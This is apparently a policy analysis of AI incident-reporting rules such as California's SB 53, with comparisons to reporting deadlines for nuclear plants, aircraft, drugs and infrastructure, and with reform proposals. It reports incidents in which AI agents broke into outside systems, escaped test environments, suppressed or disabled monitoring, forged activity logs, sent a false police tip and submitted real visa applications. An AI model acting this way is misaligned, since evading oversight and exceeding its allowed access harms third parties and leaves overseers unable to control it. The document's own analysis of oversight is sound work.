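Auditors will start checking large developers in Illinois in 2028. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and explain each deviation, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that auditors must assess internal controls and have no financial conflicts of interest. An auditor could compare the developer's internal incident log with the reports it filed.

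Auditors may not have to make that comparison. Both firms describe an audit of compliance with the whole act, but Wilson Sonsini describes one limited to the framework requirements, and its reading fits the statute better. In that narrower audit, a missing incident report would come up mainly if the company had also broken its framework's incident procedure. Either audit would start a year after the reporting duty, so a report missing in January 2027 might not be discovered until 2028 or later.

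**Information requests** are the EU's main tool. The Commission can fine a provider for an incomplete or misleading answer, up to the same maximum as for other breaches. A company that has hidden an incident must therefore reveal it when asked or risk a second offense. The AI Office could ask every provider the same routine question without suspecting any of them of a breach. For example, it could ask which incidents they considered reporting but did not.

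**Victims, researchers and journalists** can find incidents that reach other people's systems. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued five AI developers in a case under California law. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports of AI agents trying to hack a university library, getting into an Australian government health database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. By 30 September, OpenAI had notified 100 outside organizations about its models' activity, and any of them could have contacted a regulator.

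These outsiders are much less likely to notice a model that deceives its developer without touching anyone else's computers, so they are also less likely to notice that a report is missing. Reports of such deception matter most as early warnings because they could alert the authorities before anyone is harmed.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect, and concerned a safety framework rather than a late notice. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

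GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this kind of independence. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release.

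The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty appears to have followed. The case would be hard to win because the state would have to prove that OpenAI misread a document it wrote itself. A missed 15-day deadline is easier to prove once the state knows when the company discovered the incident.

Six months later, Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported, though she didn't accuse any particular company. She also said that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed, so a lack of reports to the emergency office could mean that companies are complying fully or not at all.

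### California's investigation and lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach in September 2026. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico story, says he was watching the industry's compliance with consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law. OpenAI had made binding security commitments to his office in 2025 in return for approval of its restructuring.

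California Attorney General Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Alabama, which has no AI incident deadline, had announced its own subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). A state therefore doesn't need a notification law to investigate a breach it already knows about, but such a law is supposed to help it learn of others.

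On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. This choice makes sense because a state official had already said that the breach didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The state could still use a violation of SB 53 as evidence of an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

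Xinhua reports that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Most of these incidents probably didn't require a report, because California requires one for loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Even so, the subpoena and investigation revealed far more than the incident-reporting law had.

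The complaint nevertheless accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's own chronology, OpenAI made the connection and told Hugging Face. A court would need to resolve that difference to decide when a reporting deadline started.

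Another allegation comes closer to SB 53's deception category. The lawsuit cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). If the agents' behavior met that category's full definition, OpenAI had 15 days from discovery to report it. It isn't publicly known whether the company filed a report.

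OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It points to the technical and independent reports it has published and says it has worked constructively with Bonta's office.

The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. That is less than SB 53 allows for one missing report. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misled customer as a violation. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up its profits from the alleged violations, which probably matters more to the company than $400,000.

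### EU action since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, about three weeks after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. The answers from OpenAI and Anthropic could show when each company became aware of its models' involvement, which is the date the Code's deadlines depend on. The requests don't establish that either company reported late.

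A fine would take longer because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The provider can then challenge any fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

### Whether heavy penalties discourage candor

One objection to heavy penalties is that they may make companies less honest. Suppose a company finds an incident that it should have reported three months ago. If it reports it now, it faces a fine of up to $1 million. If it says nothing and has a 5% chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most $50,000, so a company that considered only the fines would keep quiet.

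The obvious reply is that the penalty is for failing to report, not for having an incident, so a company that files on time owes nothing under the notification law. That answers the objection for punctual companies but not for late ones. For them, an authority can promise a much smaller fine if they come forward before anyone finds out. Confession is then the cheaper choice whenever:

fine for confessing late < chance of detection × fine for concealment

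If concealment carries a $1 million fine and a 5% chance of detection, the expected fine is $50,000, so the fine for confessing would have to be lower than that to encourage companies to confess. With the EU maximum of €600 million, it could be anything below €30 million. A high maximum can therefore encourage companies to confess, as long as the authority reserves it for those that hide incidents. California's clause allows this because the amount depends on severity.

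A report filed on time can still hurt the company in other ways. Bonta's complaint relies partly on what OpenAI admitted to investigators and published about its own agents, and lawyers at other companies may advise disclosing less. But Bonta also faults OpenAI for withholding information, so silence has legal risks too. Legislators could weaken the incentive to disclose less by barring the use of an incident report as evidence against the company that filed it, while letting the state prove the same facts from other records.

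## How nuclear, aviation, drug and infrastructure regulators set reporting times

A US nuclear plant must tell its regulator within an hour of declaring an emergency, and aircraft operators must report an accident immediately. Rules for drugs and critical infrastructure allow one to 15 days. Most of these systems are decades old, so they offer some evidence about which deadlines companies meet and which kinds of event suit a deadline measured in hours.

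### Nuclear plants: one, four or eight hours

*Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a plant that declares an emergency to tell state or local agencies and then immediately telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors. Less serious events have their own reporting deadlines.

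| Limit | Clock starts | Examples of triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Declaration of an emergency | Any of the emergency classes in the plant's emergency plan |
| 1 hour | Occurrence | A deliberate departure from the plant's operating limits, which NRC rules allow when safety requires it |
| 4 hours | Occurrence | An automatic shutdown of a running reactor; a safety-related event about which the company plans a press release |
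| 8 hours | Occurrence | Serious degradation of a main safety barrier; a real signal starting the emergency generators; a fault that could have prevented a safe shutdown |

Most of the events that nuclear plants must report hurt nobody. For example, a plant must call the regulator when an emergency generator starts, even if it starts when it should. Under the state AI laws, every kind of incident except deception must involve harm to be reportable. For nuclear plants, a press release also triggers a report, which keeps the public from learning of an event long before the regulator does. OpenAI gave its August 2026 finding about Astra to a news outlet first.

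No AI incident rule starts the clock when the event occurs. Doing so is practical in a nuclear control room, where operators are on duty day and night and instruments record the moment a system starts. It works less well for hidden faults. The nuclear rule covers events discovered up to three years after they occur, and a plant that finds a year-old wiring fault can't report it within eight hours of its appearance, so the clock can sensibly start only at discovery.

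The nuclear rule also handles tests more carefully than the state AI laws do. A plant doesn't have to report a safety system starting as part of a planned sequence, but it must still report an unplanned start during a test. Applied to AI, that wording would exempt a model that attacks its assigned target in a hacking test, but not one that leaves the test and attacks another company.

While the event continues, the plant's operator must immediately report any worsening, the results of its assessments, and plant behavior "that is not understood". The NRC can ask the operator to keep the telephone line open. Another rule, section 50.73, requires a written report on many of these events within 60 days of discovery.

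The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the calls let it act at once to protect the public and give it accurate information when public concern is high. Calls about some events served neither purpose, and the Commission's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) amended the rules to cut reports about events of little or no safety significance.

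### Aircraft: immediate notice and preserved evidence

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988) requires the operator to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, immediately and by the fastest means available. It does not set a deadline in hours for this notice.

An accident or a listed serious incident triggers the duty to report. An accident involves death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. The listed incidents include a fire in flight, the loss of more than half the cockpit displays, and an airliner landing on the wrong runway. They also include some near misses, such as when the crew has to follow a collision-avoidance instruction to escape a substantial risk of hitting another aircraft.

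The operator's first notice to the NTSB covers basic facts, "if available", such as the aircraft's position, the number of people aboard and the nature of the accident. A written report is due within ten days of an accident. After a listed incident that isn't an accident, the operator files a written report only if the NTSB asks for one, so a landing on the wrong runway may require only a phone call.

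The operator must also preserve the wreckage, recordings and records until the NTSB takes custody or releases them. The need to preserve evidence is one reason notice must be prompt. Holland & Knight (2010) explain that the NTSB added engine failures that throw out debris to the list of reportable incidents because it had already lost critical evidence through late notice. It added five other kinds of incident at the same time.

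For an AI incident, the equivalent of an aircraft's wreckage is the activity logs and the exact version of the model, including its tools and permissions. A company can overwrite all of these in an ordinary week without meaning to hide anything. Signatories of the EU's Code must keep incident records for five years, but a regulator that learns of an incident late may find that nobody saved the most useful records.

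### Drugs: seven days, 15 days and every quarter

Drug trials are more like internal use of an AI model than power plants are, because the product isn't on sale yet. In the US, a company generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new drug on people. The company then has two deadlines under *IND safety reporting* in the Code of Federal Regulations (IND stands for investigational new drug).

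The company, or sponsor, has seven calendar days to report an unexpected reaction that kills a patient or puts one at immediate risk of death, if evidence suggests the drug caused it. The sponsor has 15 days to report other serious, unexpected reactions, such as one that puts a patient in hospital. A reaction is "unexpected" if the brochure describing the drug's known risks doesn't list it, or lists only a milder form.

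These deadlines also start at different points. The seven days run from when the sponsor first receives the information, and the 15 days from when it determines that the information qualifies for reporting. If the information arrives on 1 March and the sponsor makes its determination on 20 March, a report of a death is due on 8 March and a report of a hospital stay on 4 April. The due dates are 27 days apart, although the periods differ by only eight days. To keep sponsors from postponing the determination, the rule requires them to investigate all safety information promptly.

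The sponsor must also report within 15 days any findings from animal or laboratory tests that suggest a significant risk to people, even if nobody has fallen ill and someone else ran the tests. The same deadline applies to a clinically important rise in the rate of a known serious reaction, and to a pattern that appears only when the sponsor analyzes many cases together. The state AI laws have no equivalent requirement for a dangerous test result or a series of small events.

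The Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires companies to report a serious and unexpected reaction to an approved drug within 15 days of learning of it. Other reactions go into periodic reports, which are quarterly for the first three years after approval and annual after that. Each quarterly report is due within 30 days of the end of the quarter, and the FDA can change the schedule. California, by contrast, lets AI developers set the schedule for their summaries of internal risk.

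Each report on an individual patient must also give the date the company received the information, so the FDA can check whether the report is late. California, New York and Illinois don't require their AI incident forms to include this date.

### Critical infrastructure: a day, three days and a month

The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) covers the cybersecurity of important services such as energy, transport and health care. Potential harm can trigger a report under the directive. A chart from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists events that have caused or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or damage to others.

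The company first sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the incident, stating whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries (European Union, 2022). Within 72 hours, it sends a notification that adds an initial assessment of severity and impact, along with any available technical traces of the attack. A final report follows within a month of that notification.

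A power company that learns of an attack at 09:00 on 1 March would have until 09:00 on 2 March to send the warning and until 09:00 on 4 March to send the notification. If it sent the notification on 4 March, its final report would be due on 4 April. If the incident were still unresolved, the company would have to send a progress report by that date and a final report within a month of handling the incident. The EU's Code for AI models also requires staged reports, but allows 60 days after resolution for the last one.

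The authority must in turn respond to the early warning without undue delay, and where possible within 24 hours, according to Hannes Snellman's *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations*. None of the AI incident rules sets a deadline for the regulator to respond.

The US has set deadlines for reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure but doesn't yet apply them. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires a report within 72 hours after an organization reasonably believes that a substantial cyber incident has occurred, and within 24 hours after it makes a ransom payment. Congress left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), as Alston & Bird explain. New York and Illinois later set the same 72-hour deadline for AI incidents, also counted from reasonable belief. CIRCIA may have been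 their model, though neither state appears to have said so.

CISA proposed its rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. Lobbying may change the rule further, since Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* describes the review as a last-minute chance for companies to give their views.

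Congress chose a 72-hour deadline more than four years ago, but no private company has had to meet it yet. California wrote its definition of an AI incident into the statute, and the reporting duty took effect three months after the governor signed the bill. That definition is poor in places, but a better one delayed four years by rulemaking wouldn't have covered any of the incidents of 2026.

### Facts first, causes later

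The table applies these rules to the earlier example of a forged activity log, assuming that each rule covers this kind of event. In that example, an alert was issued on day 10 but not read, an engineer discovered the forgery on day 20 and the lawyers made their determination on day 40.

| Rule | First notice due | Fuller report |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 8 hours | Day 0, or day 20 if the clock starts at discovery | Day 80 |
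| Aviation, immediately | Day 20 in practice | On request, for an incident without an accident |
| Drug trial, 7 days from receipt | Day 27, or day 17 if an unread alert counts | As soon as more information is available |
| Drug trial, 15 days from determination | Day 55 | As soon as more information is available |
| EU infrastructure, 24 hours from awareness | Day 21 | Day 23, then about day 53 |
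| US infrastructure, 72 hours from reasonable belief | Day 23 | Details depend on the final rule |
| California AI law, 15 days from discovery | Day 35, on the likeliest reading | None required |

These regulators generally require a first notice describing what the company has observed, and a later report explaining it. An airline knows within minutes that an aircraft has landed on the wrong runway, but may need weeks to learn why. Separating the two reports removes the main excuse for waiting. The state AI laws require the short first notice but not the second report.

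Short deadlines also produce mistakes, and the older systems make them easy to correct. A nuclear plant that reports an event and later finds that it didn't qualify can telephone again to retract the notice. It is unclear how often plants do this, but the figure would show how many unnecessary calls an eight-hour limit produces. A drug company's report of a patient's death isn't an admission that the drug was responsible, and the company can still deny that it was. AI developers in the three states can amend their reports, which should let them withdraw a mistaken one.

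### How often companies report late

The best figures on late reporting come from medicine, where reports carry the date of receipt. *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA under the 15-day rule. It found that of more than 1.6 million reports from 2004 to 2014, about 90% arrived on time and 160,000 were late, according to *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015), an article from Marinovic's university.

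Reports of deaths did worse. About 12% of them were late, compared with about 9% of the others, and almost 6% took more than 90 days, compared with 4%. (Andrews also writes that more than 75,000 reports took three to six months and almost 40,000 took longer. Those two groups together are too large to fit the percentages, so the 75,000 probably includes the 40,000.)

The FDA wants the raw information and doesn't ask companies to settle the cause first, so the extra time a death might take to investigate is a weak excuse for delay. The researchers saw no plausible practical reason for delays of several months. They thought their figures understated the problem, since a company can misstate the date of receipt or downgrade a reaction to "not serious". The FDA has complained of both in enforcement letters.

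Medical device manufacturers have 30 days to report adverse events to the FDA. The BMJ Group's press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarizes a 2025 study of 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% on time and 13.6% late, and most of the late reports took more than six months. The remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. The press release's opening figure of over 1.2 million missed deadlines includes these undated reports, and only about 600,000 were demonstrably late.

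Companies were better at reporting deaths on time in this study than in the drug study. About 7% of death reports were late, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports, so companies don't always delay the worst news. But three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. AI has few large developers, so one company that habitually reports late could account for most of the delay.

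*Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* estimates how much late reporting delays the detection of drug reactions. Regulators look for drugs that are reported with a particular reaction more often than chance would explain, and the study recalculated when that pattern would have emerged if every report had arrived 15 days after the reaction began. For severe muscle breakdown in patients taking rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug, detection moved from at least five months after the drug's release to the first month. For a dangerous reaction to the antipsychotic aripiprazole, one of the three statistical methods showed no improvement.

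That study measured the whole reporting lag, including the time before a doctor or patient told anyone, so companies that reported on time could have produced only part of the gain.

### Where AI differs

A reporting deadline measured in hours only works if staff can recognize the trigger within that time. Nuclear and aviation rules mostly name physical events that operators can identify quickly, such as the start of emergency cooling. Deciding whether a model's deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" may take weeks, so an eight-hour limit on that decision would lead developers to guess or not report at all.

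Some AI events are as definite as a valve opening, though, such as an agent in a sealed test reaching the internet or model weights leaving secure storage. On about 26 May 2026, OpenAI staff noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. If the law had named this as a trigger and required a call to the regulator within eight hours of discovery, the call would have been due more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. So the lack of clear triggers is partly a choice by legislators.

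Knowing what such an event means is harder. Nuclear engineers have analyzed how a plant should behave, and the eight-hour list includes finding the plant in an "unanalyzed condition" that significantly degrades its safety. Drug sponsors have a brochure of expected reactions. AI developers have no comparable baseline, and much of a new frontier model's behavior is unanalyzed when staff start using it.

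Regulators in the older industries can also enforce their deadlines in ways that AI regulators can't. The NRC stations inspectors at nuclear plants, so an operator that doesn't call in an event has a fair chance of being caught. It can also act against the plant's license. In the US, AI developers have no inspectors stationed with them and need no general operating license, and a large developer faces a penalty of at most $1 million the first time it fails to report.

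Licensing alone doesn't ensure timely reports. The FDA can withdraw approval of a drug if the company fails to report, yet companies still sent 160,000 reports late. Patients may need the drug, so the threat of withdrawal is hardly credible for an ordinary delay. Inspectors probably matter more, because they make delays more likely to be detected and don't require the regulator to shut anything down.

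AI regulators may also receive only a handful of reports a year. The FDA received about 640,000 in 2013, according to Andrews, enough to find patterns that no single report reveals. A three-sentence report is useful as one of thousands, but if it is the only one that year, officials need to know how the incident happened. The second, longer report is therefore more important for AI than for drugs.

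### Whether to copy the tiers

Few people seem to have argued in print for or against giving AI developers these particular time limits. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) support the general approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the final report of Governor Newsom's working group. They reason that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm, and that existing agencies might be able to handle many of the problems that reporting reveals. But their principle concerns the effects of AI after deployment, which leaves out months of internal use, and they don't recommend a specific time limit.

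AI's newness is a poor reason to delay setting tiered deadlines, even though other industries refined theirs through long experience. The NRC's rule dates from 1983, and the agency had amended it at least 11 times by 2023. The NRC trimmed its list of reportable events when reports proved unimportant, while aviation's list grew when investigators lost evidence. Both agencies needed reports before they could learn which ones they needed, so AI regulators should ​expect to revise their rules too. The Code of Federal Regulations shows that the NRC kept the limits of one, four and eight hours in its newer Part 53 rules, even though those rules are meant to accommodate reactor designs with little operating history.

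The burden of reporting is a more practical worry. Mascellino reports that many commenters on CISA's proposal asked for a narrower scope and closer alignment with other federal rules. But CIRCIA will cover many organizations, some of them small, while only a few companies train frontier models. An extra phone call would be very little work for them. Their lawyers' time would be a larger expense, but a clear trigger would reduce it.

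According to an editorial published with the device study, waiting for manufacturers to report can only supplement active surveillance, in which researchers search routine health records for signs of harm. This reasoning applies even more strongly to AI, because an incident inside a company may leave no trace outside it.

The drug-trial rule is probably a better model for AI than the nuclear one. It covers products that aren't yet on sale and requires reports of worrying test results even when the risk is uncertain. On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. A duty to report findings that *suggest* a significant risk would have covered that conclusion. The trigger that California dropped left it unclear whether such a finding counted as "attaining" a threshold.

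But the FDA would already have information about the drug when it received such a report, because the sponsor had to describe the drug and the planned trial before giving the drug to anyone. A state official who received the notice about Astra might not have known that the model existed.

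## Proposals for earlier and broader reporting

In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and that the police complained about the delay of about two months. Nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic detected the tip, so a shorter legal deadline would have made little difference.

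The proposals that followed the Hugging Face breach differ in which part of the reporting lag they would shorten.

### Monitoring models before release

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked for California's SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier, to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company asked for mandatory monitoring of models during training and evaluation, to catch serious events such as a model breaking into computer systems or reading confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

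Monitoring shortens detection time, which no current deadline limits, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand what the monitor found. After OpenAI's alert of 27 June, for example, on-call staff let the hacking test continue. A monitoring rule would work better if it also set a deadline for a person to review serious alerts. Unless legislators widen the definition of a critical safety incident, a company could detect more events without having to report any of them.

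OpenAI said its new safeguards had taken "substantial engineering work" and "meaningful compute". Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such costs could become a "moat" protecting established developers, though he added that the protections may be needed anyway. OpenAI had argued in 2025 that large firms can absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often can't.

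A rough calculation supports part of this criticism. The 58-day training run on 50,000 chips described earlier uses about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. If monitoring added 3%, it would cost $4.2 million. That is 4.2% of annual revenue for a start-up earning $100 million, and 0.02% for a company earning $20 billion. But the start-up would already be spending $140 million on the run, and companies training models below 10^26 operations would pay nothing, because SB 53 doesn't cover them.

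### Triggers that don't require harm

Arnold and Llerena would change which events must be reported. They object that a developer often can't tell whether an event involved deception, or increased the risk to the public, until someone has investigated it. Under the law, the company is therefore expected to know this before it files the report that should start the investigation.

They would instead require reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They suggest reporting unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. They would require reports of stolen model weights and loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

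This mainly shortens the time it takes to recognize a reportable event. On about 26 May, OpenAI staff noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. They could have recognized this as a security failure that day, without a legal opinion on catastrophic risk. Under California's existing 15-day deadline, a report would have been due on about 10 June, a month before the breach.

Arnold and Llerena think that only a small share of incidents needs a rapid response, and that many others, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could have more relaxed deadlines. If a fast report would interfere with containing an incident, the company would send a minimal notice, then a fuller report once the event was over or officials asked for one. Their plan could therefore shorten the time it takes to recognize an incident while lengthening the statutory deadline for reporting it.

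The word "unexpected" is the weak point, because a company that has already seen ten models escape their test environments could say it expected another escape. Arnold and Llerena accept that some events will matter less once people understand them, and they want a regulator with narrow rulemaking power to keep the list current. Rulemaking can be slow, though. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted this about CIRCIA, the US cyber-reporting law, which still lacks a settled definition of a reportable incident.

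Federal agencies have since written a definition that legislators could borrow. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. Hoefer notes that an event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company.

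One of Hoefer's examples shows the difference from state law. Anthropic told a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. This looks like a control incident, but it fits none of California's four categories well, since it hurt nobody and the model wasn't obviously deceiving Anthropic.

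The federal definition excludes a model that follows a criminal's instructions, so it could supplement the state categories but not replace them. The practices are also voluntary, although they include notifying the government. The White House's Super Intelligence Force went further in October, saying developers must disclose incidents immediately, but that demand doesn't appear to be based on any statute with a deadline. It put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing the reporting process.

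GovAI would also make near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts any event that could have caused harm, which might include every attempt by an agent to reach a blocked website. The federal guidance is narrower because it requires a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Even then, a company with good safeguards and careful logging might report more near misses than a careless competitor, so regulators shouldn't use the number of reports as a measure of safety.

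GovAI also recommends more reliable attribution, meaning better ways to tell whose agent did something. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI revealed its models' role on 21 July. If the agent's traffic had identified its operator, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI as soon as it noticed the attack.

### California's 48-hour proposal

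On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a set of recommendations from the California Government Operations Agency, which consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The main recommendations include requiring more kinds of incident reports and cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story reprinted by Lost Coast Outpost.

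The table applies the ideas so far to the earlier example of a forged activity log, with an alert on day 10, an engineer's discovery on day 20 and the lawyers' determination on day 40.

| Change to California's rules | Report due if the clock starts with the engineer | Report due if it starts with the lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 35 | Day 55 |
| 48 hours instead of 15 days | Day 22 | Day 42 |
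| Staff must review serious alerts within a day | Day 26 | Day 46 |
| Any tampering with logs is reportable, so the lawyers have nothing to decide | Day 35 | Day 35 |
| All three | Day 13 | Day 13 |

The 48-hour limit moves the report forward by 13 days however the company reads the law. A simpler trigger moves it forward by 20 days, but only if the company would otherwise wait for its lawyers. Better monitoring could add up to ten more days by raising the alert as soon as the model forges the log.

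The gain is smaller for a company that must also report to New York and Illinois. From January 2027 it must write a report within 72 hours anyway, so California's new limit would bring its first filing forward by one day.

Some of the other recommendations would help the state find incidents that companies miss or conceal. Independent auditors would test models through "all stages of model training, development, and deployment", in the words of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. But auditors need the companies' goodwill, and Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that they are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. The agency therefore suggests that officials might assign auditors to companies.

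The state could also order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. This power makes the reporting deadline more important, because an office that can stop the model might prevent 13 days of further harm if it receives the report on day 22 instead of day 35. An office that can only read the report gains little from receiving it earlier.

None of these proposals is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, though Congress could override it before then.

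### Reporting a new capability

A wider incident trigger still wouldn't cover a model that has become dangerous but hasn't yet caused an incident. The proposal closest to the capability trigger that California dropped comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Its *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* proposes that a developer write a risk report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The developer would also have to argue that the deployment was safe.

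In the earlier example of a model that staff used for 180 days before release, the states first learned of its hacking ability on day 151. If the company had been required to file a risk report before internal use began, and had tested for hacking first, the states would have known by day 0. The company also could not have avoided a report by not making an assessment.

But only deployment triggers a report. If the company's first tests missed the ability and better tests revealed it on day 45, the original report would be wrong, and this trigger would not require a new one. A law could fix that with a second deadline, such as 15 days from any result that contradicts the last report. Developers would also argue about what "substantially more capable" means, especially if they improved a model a little every week.

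Other proposals focus on publishing safety frameworks. CSIS counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, along with the three state laws, as part of an emerging consensus on this approach. A regulator can learn a company's thresholds from its framework, but not when a model crosses one. California's recommendation to expand incident reporting gives legislators a chance to restore the dropped trigger, and this time to cover companies that can't rule out a crossing.

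The industry's own approach is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), which represents leading developers, treats briefing a government agency on a novel capability as information sharing, separate from formal incident reporting. The exchange can be informal, and the two sides agree on what is useful to share. This might lead to franker and earlier conversations than a legally required report would, but it also lets the company decide whether to brief the agency.

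California's agency has also suggested requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This figure would reveal a capability indirectly, and it might have given officials some warning before Anthropic's November announcement about AI-accelerated progress.

### What earlier reports would cost

The most obvious drawback is false alarms, but handling them would probably be affordable. If five companies each reported 80 loss-of-control incidents a year, roughly the number OpenAI disclosed to California's investigators, and an official spent two working days on each report, the work would take about four people. New York's new office would have to hire, but the expense would be trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model. A greater danger is that if 390 of the 400 reports are harmless, officials may stop reading carefully and miss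 the other ten.

Early reports would also contain little detail. Arnold and Llerena list what they wanted to know about the Hugging Face breach, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had, how long detection took, and whether there had been earlier warnings. A company could answer few of those questions in 48 hours, and California's form includes none of them. Shortening the deadline without requiring a second report would mostly give officials less information sooner. Arnold and Llerena would also give officials investigative powers, because officials often can't know what to ask until after a serious event.

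A fuller report is more sensitive because it might explain how a model got past its monitors or describe an unpatched flaw in widely used software. IAPS would send indicators of insider threats mainly to regulators, in confidence. Arnold and Llerena want secure sharing to extend to federal agencies, US allies and companies at risk, but each additional recipient could leak the information. Giving each recipient only the information it needs would reduce that risk. The maker of the flawed software needs the technical details within days, while a state emergency agency needs to know only that a model found a serious flaw and used it.

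Another problem, according to Hoefer, is that a candid report shows what a company knew and when, which is information plaintiffs and prosecutors want. GovAI proposes testing safe harbors, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and honest reports.

A shutdown power could further discourage companies from reporting. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it might fear a complete one-day shutdown far more than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for not reporting. California's agency reserves the power for companies that refuse to act, which should reassure a company that reports an incident and contains it. Legislators would be wise to write that condition into the law.

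### Transparency first, or power to act

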